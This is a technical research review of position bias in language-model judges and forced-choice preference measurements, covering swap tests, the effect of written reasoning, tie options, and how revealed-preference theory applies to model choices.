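In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) gave the same pairs of answers to eight single-pass decision models, which wrote nothing, and seven judge models, which wrote a short explanation before their verdict. The position test used 439 questions from public preference datasets, and every prompt included an instruction to ignore the order of the answers.

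They sent each prompt twice unchanged and once with the answers swapped. Their measure, the excess, is the share of verdicts that change after the swap minus the share that change when the prompt is repeated unchanged. A judge that changes 15 percent of its verdicts after the swap and 9 percent on repetition has an excess of 6 percentage points. They call a model biased only if its excess is reliably above 5 points.

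All eight single-pass models showed position bias. The excess was 8 points for Jev and 24 for Tev1, the highest of the eight. None of the five judges from 2026, which include GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, exceeded 6 points. The two judges from 2024 reached 37 and 21 points.

Lukassen and colleagues caution that their design cannot show that writing an explanation removes the bias. The single-pass models also differ from the judges in their fine-tuning, the format of the request and how the experimenters read off the verdict. Two other results count against a simple link between explanations and less bias. The judges from 2024 also wrote explanations, but order still affected them strongly. Perplexity Decider, a single-pass model built on one of the 2026 judges, Qwen3.8-27B, had a position effect no larger than Jev's.

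The excess also favours models whose verdicts vary at random. Let $p_1$ be the probability that a judge names answer $x$ when it comes first, and $p_2$ the probability when it comes second. If the runs are independent, the expected excess for that pair, averaged over both starting orders, is

$$E = (p_1 - p_2)^2$$

The model from the earlier example, with 80 and 35 percent, has an expected excess of about 20 percent if it samples its verdicts. A single-pass model with the same probabilities always names the more probable answer, so every swap changes its verdict and its excess is 100 percent. Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge that the excess can understate the bias of an inconsistent judge, but consider the difference small in their case. The difference could matter for Claude Haiku 5.5 and Qwen3.8-27B, which changed about 9 percent of their verdicts on repetition. GPT-6.1 Sol changed only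 1.8 percent, the same as Jev, so the excess can understate its position effect only slightly.

### Which single-pass verdicts flip

The single-pass models' probabilities measure how confident each model was in its verdict before the prompt was changed. Lukassen and colleagues pooled the swap test with most of their other tests, such as adding a claim that most people prefer one answer. Verdicts with a probability below 0.6 flipped 30 percent of the time, and those above 0.9 flipped 3 percent. Each additional 0.1 of probability roughly halved the odds of a flip. These figures exclude an emotional tone and a fake citation on the better answer, two cues that flipped even confident verdicts.

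In the additive model, unsure verdicts flip easily because swapping the options reverses a verdict whenever the positional term favouring the chosen slot exceeds half the verdict's log-odds. At a probability of 0.6, a positional term of about 0.2 is enough, while at 0.9 it takes about 1.1. The log-odds measured in one order already include the positional term, so when a swap reverses a very confident verdict, more than half of its log-odds came from position.

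Counting only flipped verdicts misses smaller effects. In the position test and three others, the typical single-pass model kept its verdict on 19 to 24 percent of prompts while its probability moved by more than 0.10. Verdicts flipped about as often. A developer who uses these probabilities as training scores would pass the effect on even when the verdict stays the same.

### The same judge with and without an explanation

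A cleaner test keeps the judge the same and changes only whether it explains its verdict. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, ran this test on GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, using MT-Bench and RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. They measured the probability that the judge gave each answer in both orders. The shift is the difference between an answer's two probabilities, ranging from 0 if order has no effect to 1 if the verdict reverses completely.

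| Judge and benchmark | Average shift, verdict only | Average shift, explanation first | Squared shift, verdict only | Squared shift, explanation first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, RewardBench | 0.087 | 0.086 | 0.037 | 0.083 |
| GPT-4o, MT-Bench | 0.132 | 0.108 | 0.056 | 0.100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, RewardBench | 0.329 | 0.357 | 0.154 | 0.193 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MT-Bench | 0.355 | 0.312 | 0.172 | 0.174 |

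The average shift was about the same with or without an explanation, but the squared shift, which gives more weight to large shifts, was higher with an explanation in every row. When GPT-4o explained itself, its average and squared shifts were almost equal, which happens only if nearly every pair shifts completely or not at all. The explanation replaced many small order effects with fewer complete reversals.

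Wang and colleagues attribute this to sharpening, in which the judge's verdict is practically fixed once it has written one line of reasoning. On RewardBench, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's verdict fell from 0.065 to 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Some of the rise in the squared shift may therefore come from the measurement. A judge that gives $x$ a probability of 80 percent in one order and 35 percent in the other has a squared shift of 0.20. If it instead writes one explanation per order, always reaches a verdict with full certainty, and favours $x$ at the same two rates, the squared shift averages 0.59, although order influences the judge no more than before. Wang and colleagues had the judges always write the most probable next token, so their explanations were not random draws, but each result still rests on one explanation per order. The table is good evidence that writing an explanation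 doesn't remove the position effect, but weaker evidence that it makes the effect larger.

The explanations raised Llama's accuracy on RewardBench from 68.6 to 74.2 percent, while GPT-4o's fell from 90.5 to 88.6. So the reasoning exposed differences between the answers that Llama otherwise missed, but the order of the answers still affected its verdicts about as much as before.

Buchanan and Foster ran a similar comparison on their investment questions with four small models. When the models had to explain their reasoning first, the positional term $b$ rose from 0.2 to 2.6 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.4 to 1.5 for Ministral 3 and from 0.7 to 2.1 for Gemma 2. For Qwen 3 8B it went from 0.3 to −1.1, so a slight lean towards the first investment became a clear lean towards the second. The models' choices also generally became more deterministic. This may be because reasoning scaled up $q$ and $b$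 together, as a lower temperature does, though that would not explain why $b$ changed sign for Qwen.

*Does Thinking Help Fairness?* (2026) shows how sharpening can happen during reasoning. The study followed models as they reasoned about pairs of prompts that should have received the same answer. The gap between the two prompts grew steadily towards its maximum when the model ended up giving different answers, but stayed near zero when the answers agreed. The study did not vary the order of options, but a small early preference for one position could plausibly grow in the same way.

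### When order affects which reasons turn up

So far, this report has treated the effects of position and reasons as separate and added them together. The two are harder to separate in *Tampered ML* (2026). There, models compared the design of a machine learning experiment with a version containing a planted flaw, and their choice often depended on which design came first.

The study then checked the explanations that models gave in the order where they had chosen correctly. Among the more capable models, more than 86 percent of those explanations identified the planted flaw. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 was 92 percent, although its position bias was among the most visible. So a model could identify the decisive reason in one order and still choose the flawed design in the other.

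The study offers no clear explanation for this effect, but suggests that reading the flawed experiment changes how the model judges the original one. The model wasn't breaking a tie, because one design was worse and the model could explain why. The effect also doesn't look like a fixed bonus for a slot. A swap test would record it as part of $b$, but the order seems to influence which reasons the model finds, and more reasoning won't correct the judgment if it starts from the wrong reasons.

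### Longer reasoning or harder questions

Other evidence suggests that reasoning reduces position bias. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* gave models several documents, one of which contained the answer to a question, and varied that document's position. Reasoning models were less affected by its position than other models, and the study concludes that spending more tokens on reasoning is an effective general remedy. But the reasoning models differ from the others in more than the length of their output, and finding a passage that answers a question is a different task from choosing between two good answers.

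Comparing a model's long and short reasoning to see which goes with more position bias could mislead, because the model itself determines how long it reasons. Position has the most influence on close questions, and these may also lead the model to reason longest. Length and bias would then rise together even if neither caused the other.

Several studies show that the length of a model's reasoning depends on the question and on the model's first guess. *The First Impression Problem* (2025) compared reasoning models' quick answers with their reasoning on the same questions. On a character-counting task in Chinese, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 557 tokens when its quick answers were closer to its reasoning and 736 when they were further from it. Ko, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *FLEX-Judge*, trained a judge to reason about images and found that it wrote more on the kinds of task where reasoning improved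 its accuracy most, which they take as a sign that harder tasks lead to longer reasoning.

Position can even affect how long a model reasons. In *Tampered ML*, several models reasoned longer and reported less confidence when the original design came second, so sorting those answers by reasoning length would partly sort them by the order of the options.

Longer reasoning can also go with less bias without causing it. *Value Leakage* (2026) tested whether models' own values influence their numerical estimates. In Claude Opus 4.7, longer reasoning went with less bias on eight of nine questions. But models tended to reason longer, and make more estimates, when their first estimate fell on the side of a threshold that their values disfavoured. Such a first estimate could cause both the longer reasoning and the lower bias, so the paper warns against attributing the lower bias to longer reasoning.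 It recommends changing the model's reasoning effort instead, because the experimenter controls it.

*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tested six biases known from people, including anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences an estimate. It asked the same questions with reasoning limits of 0, 1,000, 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, and the biases did not reliably shrink as the limit rose. To apply the method to position bias, an experimenter would ask each question in both orders at every limit, repeat each request several times, and calculate $q$ and $b$ separately.

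Another way to hold the question fixed is to cut off one piece of reasoning at several points and make the model answer from what it has written so far. *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) does this and reports that both accuracy and commitment to an answer grow as the reasoning proceeds. The growing commitment makes a simple count of reversals hard to interpret. A model that favours one slot at the start would reverse more reliably after later cuts because it is more committed, even if the slot's influence never grew relative to the model's preference between the options.

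### Reasoning on the law school test

Reasoning can also reduce the effect of position by helping a model find the right answer. All eight models in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* reasoned before answering, and reordering the options had no significant effect on any model's accuracy. The study also switched off reasoning in two of them. GPT-5's accuracy on 1,037 older questions fell from 98.8 to 95.5 percent, and Claude Opus 4's fell from 97.9 to 95.4 percent.

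The study didn't shuffle the options with reasoning switched off, so it doesn't show whether reasoning made the answers less dependent on order. Ok and colleagues' formula does give an upper limit on that dependence. With five options, a model that averages 98.8 percent accuracy over all rotations can change its answer on at most 6 percent of questions. At 95.5 percent, the limit is about 22 percent. By raising accuracy, reasoning leaves fewer questions on such a test where position could change the answer, whether or not it weakens the position bias itself.

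The repeated runs also help explain why the two small models often changed their answers after shuffling. The smaller one, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, gave the same answer in five identical runs on only 35 percent of the questions. When five runs are not unanimous, at least four of the ten pairs of runs disagree, so two identical requests must have produced different answers at least 26 percent of the time. Shuffling turned right answers into wrong ones, or the reverse, on 30 percent of questions. The two figures aren't exactly comparable, because the first also counts pairs of different wrong answers, but they support the study's interpretation that much of the change was random. This model was right only 57 percent of the time. It reasoned at length, so a long chain of reasoning doesn't guarantee a stable answer.

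### When the model may answer "equal"

Forced choices hide ties, so the obvious remedy is to let the model declare one. Ko and colleagues list the tie option among the ways in which two image-judging benchmarks handle bias. It should help at least a little. If a judge calls a pair equal with probability $t$ in both orders, and a tie counts as half a win for each answer, the shift caused by order becomes

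$$(1-t)\,|p_1 - p_2|$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities of choosing $x$ when the judge names a winner. A judge that declares a tie half the time would halve its position effect. One that never declares a tie would keep all of it.

The formula assumes that offering a tie changes nothing else. Wang and colleagues tested the option on the same judges. When the judges wrote an explanation first, GPT-4o's average shift stayed at about 0.09 on RewardBench, while Llama 3.1 8B's rose from 0.36 to 0.68 there and from 0.31 to 0.62 on MT-Bench. A tie option cannot increase the shift if $p_1$ and $p_2$ stay the same. The new option, or the change in wording that came with it, must therefore have made Llama more sensitive to order, though it is unclear why.

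In the same experiment, Wang and colleagues took Llama's verdict in each order and counted opposite verdicts as a tie. Llama scored 56.7 percent on RewardBench this way, where random guessing would score 50 percent. When they instead averaged its probabilities over the two orders and then took a single verdict, it scored 73.1 percent. The two methods can differ only on pairs where the verdicts disagreed, so on many of those pairs Llama must have assigned more probability to the better answer overall, even though its verdicts followed position.

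Declared ties can hide preferences too. Wang and colleagues also had the judges score each answer alone, from 1 to 9, so the order of the answers could not affect the scores. Without writing an explanation, GPT-4o gave both answers the same most likely score on 17 percent of RewardBench pairs, and Llama did so on 35 percent. Yet the probability-weighted average of all possible scores was higher for the better answer on 72 percent of GPT-4o's tied pairs and 69 percent of Llama's. These ties came largely from rounding slight preferences to whole numbers.

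A similar problem affects single-pass models, which can express a tie by giving each answer 50 percent. Lukassen and colleagues left these ties out of their tests because a tie favors neither answer. The ties were rare, but some of Jev's may have been slight preferences, because it rounds its probabilities to two decimals.

Judges sometimes declare ties far too often. Ko and colleagues report results from MJ-Bench, which asks a judge to compare two generated images, one of them labelled as better. It gives one score with ties and one without. If the first counts every tie as an error and the second leaves tied pairs out, the ratio between them reveals roughly how often each judge declared a tie:

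| Judge | Question | Score with ties | Score without ties | Implied share of ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Which image fits the prompt? | 61.5% | 62.5% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | Which image is safer? | 35.3% | 100% | 65% |
| Gemini Ultra | Which image is safer? | 13.1% | 95.1% | 86% |
| Claude 3 Opus | Which image has fewer defects? | 11.9% | 70.4% | 83% |
| FLEX-VL-7B | Which image is safer? | 57.5% | 66.9% | 14% |

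GPT-4o almost always picked a winner when asked which image fitted the prompt, but apparently called about two thirds of the safety pairs equal. (These shares are approximate, since one result for Claude 3 Opus on another question is slightly higher with ties than without.) Whenever GPT-4o did pick the safer image, it was right. It may have decided only the obvious cases, or it may have avoided choosing between two images it considered unsafe. Either way, it would look very stable in a swap test on those pairs, even though it seldom picked a winner.

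At the other extreme, a judge can ignore the tie option, as Llama 3.1 8B did on Usami and colleagues' reworded answers. A low reversal rate therefore needs a check on whether the judge uses ties correctly. An experimenter could do this with the equivalent programs from the same study by adding a single bug to one program in each pair and asking again in both orders. A judge that uses ties correctly should then choose the working program in either position, while one that overuses them would still declare a tie.

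## What choices settled by position say about preference

When a model compares two investments in both orders and picks the first-listed one each time, it chooses each investment once. This could mean that the model has no preference between them, that it prefers whatever comes first, or that it has a preference hidden by the order. Which interpretation is right matters because researchers now estimate what models value by asking them thousands of forced-choice questions.

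### Picking, slot preference and error

If a model that chooses by position is only picking, its answers show the rule it followed and don't reveal a ranking of the options. A forced choice requires an answer even when the model ranks neither option higher, and naming the first is as simple a rule as any. A model can follow this rule for ties and still have firm preferences elsewhere, just as a shopper can always take the left-hand can but care which soup is in it. In Buchanan and Foster's tests, order changed many choices between evenly matched investments, but none when one investment was better on both return and risk.

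On the slot-preference reading, a single score determines every choice, and position is part of that score. Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, imagine someone who receives two job candidates' files in a pile, ignores the contents and prefers the top location. An observer who sees her take candidate A's file will wrongly conclude that she thinks A is the better candidate. Her choices are consistent, and the observer's only mistake was to describe her options as candidates when she saw them as places in a pile. A language model fits this description well, because its choice depends only on the scores of the letters. Buchanan and Foster treat those scores as utilities, so they write that moving an option can change its value to the model.

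On the error reading, the model ranks the options, but their position distorts its answer. The remedy is to present the options in both orders and average the results. Correcting for position works well in practice. Liu and colleagues predicted unseen verdicts better once they separated the effect of position from that of quality.

The readings predict different results in three tests:

| Test | Picking | Slot preference | Error |
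|---|---|---|---|
| Make one of two tied options slightly better | It wins in both orders | It wins in both orders only if the advantage outweighs the slot | Same as slot preference |
| Score each option alone | The scores predict every choice except ties | The scores lack part of what the model prefers | The scores predict choices averaged over both orders |
| Disable whatever favours the slot | Another rule settles ties | The model's preferences change | The same ranking shows more clearly |

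Picking alone cannot explain the preferences that Yin and colleagues uncovered by raising the temperature. Slot preference and error are harder to tell apart, because both predict log-odds of $q + b$ in one order and $q - b$ in the other for every choice between two options. They differ only in whether $b$ is part of the preference, and only evidence from outside the comparison can help settle that. Huang and colleagues showed models one option at a time, and the resulting scores predicted which answers a shuffle was likely to change. The models therefore have some assessment of the options that doesn't depend on slots, which counts against the claim that no separate assessment exists. But choosing by those scores alone was less accurate than letting the model compare the options, so the scores are not simply the true ranking with the error removed. Interventions on model components could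 test the last row of the table, but nobody has yet tried them on ties.

### What a slot preference rules out

A theory that counts position as part of the preference cannot explain every choice, as Cheung and Masatlioglu (2025) show in *Frame-Dependent Random Utility*. They study shoppers who see some products with a badge such as "best-seller". A product $x$ is worth $u(x)$ without the badge and $u(x) + v(x)$ with it, where $v(x)$ is never negative, and the shopper takes the product worth most. They prove that a shopper's choices fit this model exactly when removing the badge from a product she did not choose never changes her choice.

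Their condition can also fail in sales figures that don't show individual shoppers' choices. Suppose a product without a badge has 70 percent of sales when no rival has one, 45 percent when either of two rivals alone has one, and 10 percent when both do. Each badge alone draws away 25 percent of shoppers. If shoppers were drawn to badges, anyone who left when both rivals had them would also have left for at least one of those rivals alone. At most 50 percent could then leave, so the product should keep at least 20 percent of sales, which is more than the 10 percent it has.

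If the first slot works like a badge, the theory makes a prediction about lists of three. Suppose a language model chooses laptop Y from a list that starts with laptop X. Y then beats X even when X has the first-slot bonus, so X should never win when the third laptop, Z, comes first and X has no bonus. A swap test on two options cannot check this. The prediction also assumes that the first slot always helps. Yin and colleagues found that it helped good options and hurt poor ones, so the bonus $v$ would have to be negative for some options, and the theory would then rule out much less.

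### When choices still reveal a ranking

Revealed preference theory is a way of inferring what people prefer from what they choose. If someone takes an apple when she could have had a pear, we infer that she likes the apple at least as much as the pear. The inference fails if she would have taken the pear had it been on the left.

Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f): Choice with Frames*, extend the theory to such cases. They describe each choice by the set of options $A$ and a frame $f$, which is anything observable that affects the choice but is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options. The order of a list is one example, and a default option is another. If $c(A, f)$ is the option chosen from $A$ in frame $f$, then $x$ ranks above $y$ when

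$$c(\{x, y\}, f) = x \quad \text{for every frame } f$$

With two options and two orders, this means $x$ wins both halves of a swap test. For choices at temperature zero, the inference holds however large the positional term is. If $x$ wins in both orders, then $q + b$ and $q - b$ are both positive, so their average, $q$, is also positive.

Bernheim and Rangel's *Beyond revealed preference* uses a stricter standard for judging what is good for a person. Roughly, $x$ counts as better than $y$ only if the person never chooses $y$ when $x$ is available. Under weak assumptions, this relation has no cycles, and it never overrules a choice that the person makes consistently.

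Both standards leave some pairs unranked, but those pairs aren't necessarily ties. Salant and Rubinstein assume that each frame brings one ranking to mind and that the person takes the best option by that ranking. For the choices to look like those of someone with a complete ranking in which every unranked pair is a tie, they must also meet a further condition. If $x$ can win from one set in some frame, and $y$, also in that set, can win from a second set in some frame, then $x$ must be able to win from the two sets combined in some frame.

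A fixed bonus for the first slot breaks this condition. For example, a model might score three laptops at 5.0, 5.15 and 5.3, then add 0.2 to whichever is listed first. The worst laptop beats the middle one when listed first, and the middle one beats the best when listed first. The condition then requires that the worst can win when all three are offered, but even in first place it scores only 5.2, below the best laptop's 5.3. So these reversals cannot all mean that the model rates the laptops as equal, and the same was true of reversals by the judges that Brocai and Becker tested.

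Even when the condition holds, a chooser may prefer one of two options that appear tied. Salant and Rubinstein return to the satisficer, who goes through a list of flats and takes the first that is good enough. Any satisfactory flat will be chosen if it comes first, so they all look equally good to an observer. But the satisficer may value some more than others, and anyone who controls the list could help her by putting those first.

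The both-orders ranking can also mix preference with how noticeable an option is. In another of their examples, a person considers only the few options that catch her attention soonest, and the frame is how many she has time to consider. One option then ranks above another only if it is both better and more noticeable, and her choices don't show which of these two orderings is her preference. For a language model, the frame could be a limit on its reasoning. An option might win at every limit partly because its brand name is familiar.

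If a model always chooses by position, presenting the options in both orders doesn't reveal which one it prefers. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) uses models' choices to estimate how much they would pay for particular features. Llama 3.2 3B always took the first option, so its choices gave no information about how it weighed price or features. Llama 3.3 70B had a weaker position bias, which the estimate could account for with a separate constant, and GPT-4o had little or none.

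A model's consistent choices may also be a misleading guide to its other preferences. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, show that one can identify the preferences of people who choose consistently across frames, but that extending the result to everyone requires knowing how preferences relate to sensitivity to the frame. The same problem arises across a model's questions. Suppose a model compares a cheap flight with a fast one on 100 routes and chooses consistently on 60, taking the cheap flight on 45 of those, or 75 percent. If it has hidden preferences on the other 40 routes, it could favour the cheap flight on anywhere from 45 to 85 percent of all routes.

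### The small-improvement test

Some unranked pairs may be impossible to rank, like the legal and musical careers in Joseph Raz's example. The small-improvement test is meant to detect such pairs by raising the lawyer's pay slightly and asking again. If the chooser agrees that the legal career is better than before but still doesn't prefer it to the musical one, the two careers were probably never equal.

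Position bias can produce the same result. Suppose the careers tie exactly for a model, so that $q = 0$, but the model has a positional term of 1.0. The higher pay adds 0.3 to the log-odds of the legal career, which come out as follows:

| Comparison | Better-paid or legal career first | Better-paid or legal career second |
|---|---|---|
| Original legal career against music | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Better-paid legal career against music | 1.3 | −0.7 |
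| Better-paid against original legal career | 1.3 | −0.7 |

If an experimenter always lists music first and runs the model at temperature zero, the model chooses music both before and after the other career gets a raise. A chooser that could not rank the careers and defaulted to the first option would give the same two answers. In this case, though, the careers were exactly equal before the raise, and the raise did count in the other career's favor, but its effect was smaller than the effect of position.

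Asking in both orders doesn't solve the problem if the experimenter records only the model's choices, because the model still chooses by position every time. The last row of the table is more useful. A model that detects the raise and has no position bias should choose the better-paid legal career over the original in both orders. If order still determines the choice, the raise was too small for the test to work.

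Log-odds in both orders show more than verdicts do. For this model, $q$ rises from 0 to 0.3 after the raise, although no verdict changes. If the scores are hidden, the experimenter can sample answers at temperature 1. The legal career's share, averaged over the two orders, should rise from 50 to about 56 percent, but detecting that takes several hundred answers. If $q$ stayed at zero through a series of raises, each of which the model recognised as an improvement, that would be much better evidence that it cannot rank the careers. It would not be conclusive, because models can give an advantage less weight when they have to trade it off against something else, as GPT-4.1 did with small discounts.

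A third method is to vary the legal career's pay in each order until the model's choice switches. When music is listed first, the model chooses the legal career only after it improves by more than 1.0. When the legal career is listed first, the model stops choosing it only after it worsens by more than 1.0. The midpoint between the two switch points is the true tie, and half the distance between them is the size of the position effect.

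In a small experiment, GPT-4o was asked to choose between a sum of money and a car, with the options listed in both orders. It chose the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000 and the car in both orders when it was $1,000. At $3,000, it answered A in both orders, which *Utility Engineering* presents as a sign that GPT-4o answers A to express indifference. But the results don't show how close the options must be before order decides the answer. GPT-4o could start choosing the money anywhere between $1,000 and $3,000 when the money is listed first, and anywhere between $3,000 and $10,000 when it is listed second. Being listed first might therefore be worth only a few dollars, or it might make GPT-4o take the car over $9,000. If order decided only exact ties, the car would have to be worth exactly $3,000 to GPT-4o, which would be an unlikely coincidence. GPT-4o may also lack a definite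 value for the car, since the question does not say what kind of car it is. Testing a few sums in between would have narrowed these ranges.

Letting the model decline to choose also helps, especially if it can decline in more than one way. *Mind the Gap* (2026) offered 24 models the answers "equal preference" and "depends" as well as the two options. When asked directly for their preferences, the models gave one of these neutral answers between 48 and 100 percent of the time. Qwen-3-8B mostly answered "depends", while Gemma-3-4B chose "equal preference" in about 70 percent of cases. If the models had been forced to pick an option, all of these answers would have looked like preferences. But a neutral answer does not prove a tie, because developers may have trained the model to avoid taking sides.

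### Improving an option in seven steps

Ajavi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, ran a much larger improvement test. They took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and wrote three worse and three better versions of each, changing one relevant property at a time. After discarding unclear cases, they had 100 sets of seven versions. They then had models choose between each version and each of 30 fixed outcomes, ten times in each order at temperature zero. Models should choose a better version over the same fixed outcome at least as often as they choose a worse one.

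Given two versions from the same ladder, the models chose the better one 97 percent of the time on average. But when the versions were each compared with a fixed rival, their share of wins rose or stayed level through all seven steps in only 59.5 percent of cases. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning did best, at 80.1 percent. Reasoning raised GPT-5.4's figure from 41.3 to 58.6 percent.

The share could fall if the positional term varied from one version of an outcome to the next. It would drop from 100 to 50 percent if a slightly better version happened to come with a stronger pull towards one slot, even though $q$ had risen. A constant positional term would not make the share fall, since Ajavi and colleagues averaged over both orders. Exact ties and incomparability would not explain these results either. A small improvement may fail to help an outcome that cannot be ranked against its rival,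 but it shouldn't hurt it. Separate results for each order would show how often a stronger positional pull lowered the share.

One changed answer in 20 can also break the pattern, and a model scored directly by its probabilities can fail because of a tiny decrease. That probably explains why the base version of GLM-4.5, the only model scored this way, passed in just 10.1 percent of cases although its results closely followed a rising curve. Conversely, a model that always chose the first slot would pass every test without showing any preference, because every version would win exactly half the time. This seems to have been uncommon, since Ajavi and colleagues report that most shares were close to 0 or 100 percent. The 59.5 percent figure is therefore good evidence that averaging over orders does not leave a perfectly consistent ranking, but it is a poor measure of how inconsistent the ranking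 is.

### How "Utility Engineering" treats order

*Utility Engineering* is the best-known attempt to measure a model's values from forced choices, and it follows the error reading in its method. It covers 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. For most experiments, the researchers asked each question ten times at temperature 1, swapped the options and added up the answers from both orders. They then fitted a model in which each outcome's utility varies randomly around a mean $\mu$ with standard deviation $\sigma$:

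$$P(x \text{ beats } y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ turns the gap between the two means into a probability, using the normal distribution.

If a model always answers A, whichever order the outcomes appear in, each outcome gets half the wins and the formula treats the two as equal. The paper defends this on the picking reading, partly because a model's order effects tend to favour the same position on all the pairs where its preference is weak. GPT-4o often favoured A on such pairs, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured B. A model with a standard answer for ties would show this pattern, but so would one with a constant bias toward one position that overrides its weak preferences.

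A strong position effect shrinks the estimated utility gap. If the model prefers $x$ to $y$ by 1.0 in log-odds, the formula gives a gap of 0.62 standard deviations when position has no effect, but only 0.05 when the positional term is 4.0. Twenty answers are too few to distinguish the smaller gap from zero. Comparisons with other outcomes reduce this problem. If $x$ clearly beats a third outcome that $y$ only narrowly beats, the fitted utilities will still put $x$ ahead. Averaging over both orders is therefore safer for ranking many outcomes than for claiming that a model is indifferent between two particular ones.

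A good fit also doesn't show that the utilities guide anything besides answers to such questions. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) estimated utilities for several models and tested whether the models did better work when offered a high-utility outcome as an incentive. The main result was null, although the high and low outcomes were far apart in utility. More than half of the 8,400 blind pairwise comparisons of the work were ties. Order-averaged utilities may accurately summarize what a model says it prefers without being preferences in Rubinstein and Salant's fuller sense, in which preferences reflect what is good for the chooser.

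### Several rankings in one model

Treating position effects as errors assumes that removing them leaves a single ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, argue that there are often several. They asked seven open-weight models to compare every pair within four sets of 50 items: which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two American cities had more people, and which of two radioactive isotopes had the longer half-life. They presented each pair in both orders, under four wordings and with random letters as labels.

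The answers were often circular. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive and the executive before an old woman, but the old woman before the athlete. Chawla and colleagues tested whether random noise around a single ranking could explain such results. Under that explanation, if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A should beat C at least as often as A beats B or B beats C, whichever rate is higher. The models violated this rule more than noise could explain in nearly every combination of model and task.

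They also repeated the test within each order and wording, and the violations remained. Position bias could still produce violations in this test, because the same item of a pair always came first in each half of the data. With the three laptops from the earlier example, one ranking and a constant bonus for coming first can produce a circle. The worst laptop beats the middle one when it comes first, the middle one beats the best when it comes first, and the best beats the worst even from second place.

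The data pooled over both orders are stronger evidence. Averaging the two orders always keeps the option with the higher $q$ ahead, so adding a positional term to a single ranking cannot produce a circle like GPT-OSS's in the pooled data. It could still produce some of the milder violations, in which A beats C by too little, if the term were especially large for that pair.

Chawla and colleagues propose that each answer comes from one of several rankings, chosen at random. A mixture of consistent rankings can easily run in circles. If a third of the answers follow the order A, B, C, a third follow B, C, A and a third follow C, A, B, then A beats B two times in three, B beats C two times in three, and C beats A two times in three. Their formula for the probability that item $i$ beats item $j$ is

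$$p_{ij} = \sum_k \pi_k \left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2} + (1 - \alpha_k)\,\sigma(\theta_{ik} - \theta_{jk})\right]$$

where $\pi_k$ is the share of answers that use ranking $k$, $\theta_{ik}$ is the score of item $i$ in that ranking, and $\sigma$ turns a gap in scores into a probability, as in the Bradley–Terry model. The term $\alpha_k$ is the share of those answers that a coin toss decides.

To check that the extra rankings were not just fitting noise, they held back a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted them from the rest. The mixture matched or beat a single ranking in most cases, with the largest gains on the moral dilemmas and the isotopes. The number of rankings varied widely. Google's Gemma 4 31B, for example, used one on the moral dilemmas, where it protected children and pregnant women, but about three on the jokes.

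A model can have several rankings without having several sets of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B put Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its rankings and forty-first in its main one, which is confusion about a fact. Some estimates of the number of rankings are also uncertain. In simulations, the method recovered up to four rankings well but did worse with five, and the estimate for DeepSeek on the moral dilemmas was 4.9, with a maximum of five.

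The formula has no term for position. When data from both orders are pooled, answers that follow the slot look like coin tosses, so the estimate of $\alpha_k$ will include their effect. The order of the options might also affect which ranking a model uses, much as mood does for a person Salant and Rubinstein describe. She picks the best option in a good mood and the worst in a bad one, so no single ranking can explain her choices. Estimating the shares $\pi_k$ separately for each order would test whether this happens in a model. If the shares changed with the order, neither a bonus for a slot nor an error around one ranking would describe the model correctly.

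### Identical stockings

People also follow position when nothing else separates the options. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers said which of four pairs of nylon stockings, laid out in a row, was the best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the right-most one almost four times as often as the left-most. None gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had affected their choice when asked. In Christenfeld's 1995 study, by contrast, people favoured the middle, both on grocery shelves and in rows of toilet stalls.

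The shoppers surely had preferences about clothes, so a strong effect of position on choices between identical options does not show that a chooser has no preferences. As with the shoppers' explanations, when a model justifies choosing the first answer by its clarity, that reason may have played no part in the choice.

The causes probably differ between shoppers and models. Shoppers walk along a table, remember what they have just handled and may put off deciding until the end, while a model receives the whole list as text. Many models also lean towards the first option, whereas the shoppers leaned towards the right. Each shopper chose only once, so the percentages cannot show whether everyone leaned mildly to the right or some people leaned strongly. Asking the same shopper again with the stockings rearranged would not settle this, because she would remember her first answer. A model can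 answer the same question a thousand times without remembering its earlier answers.
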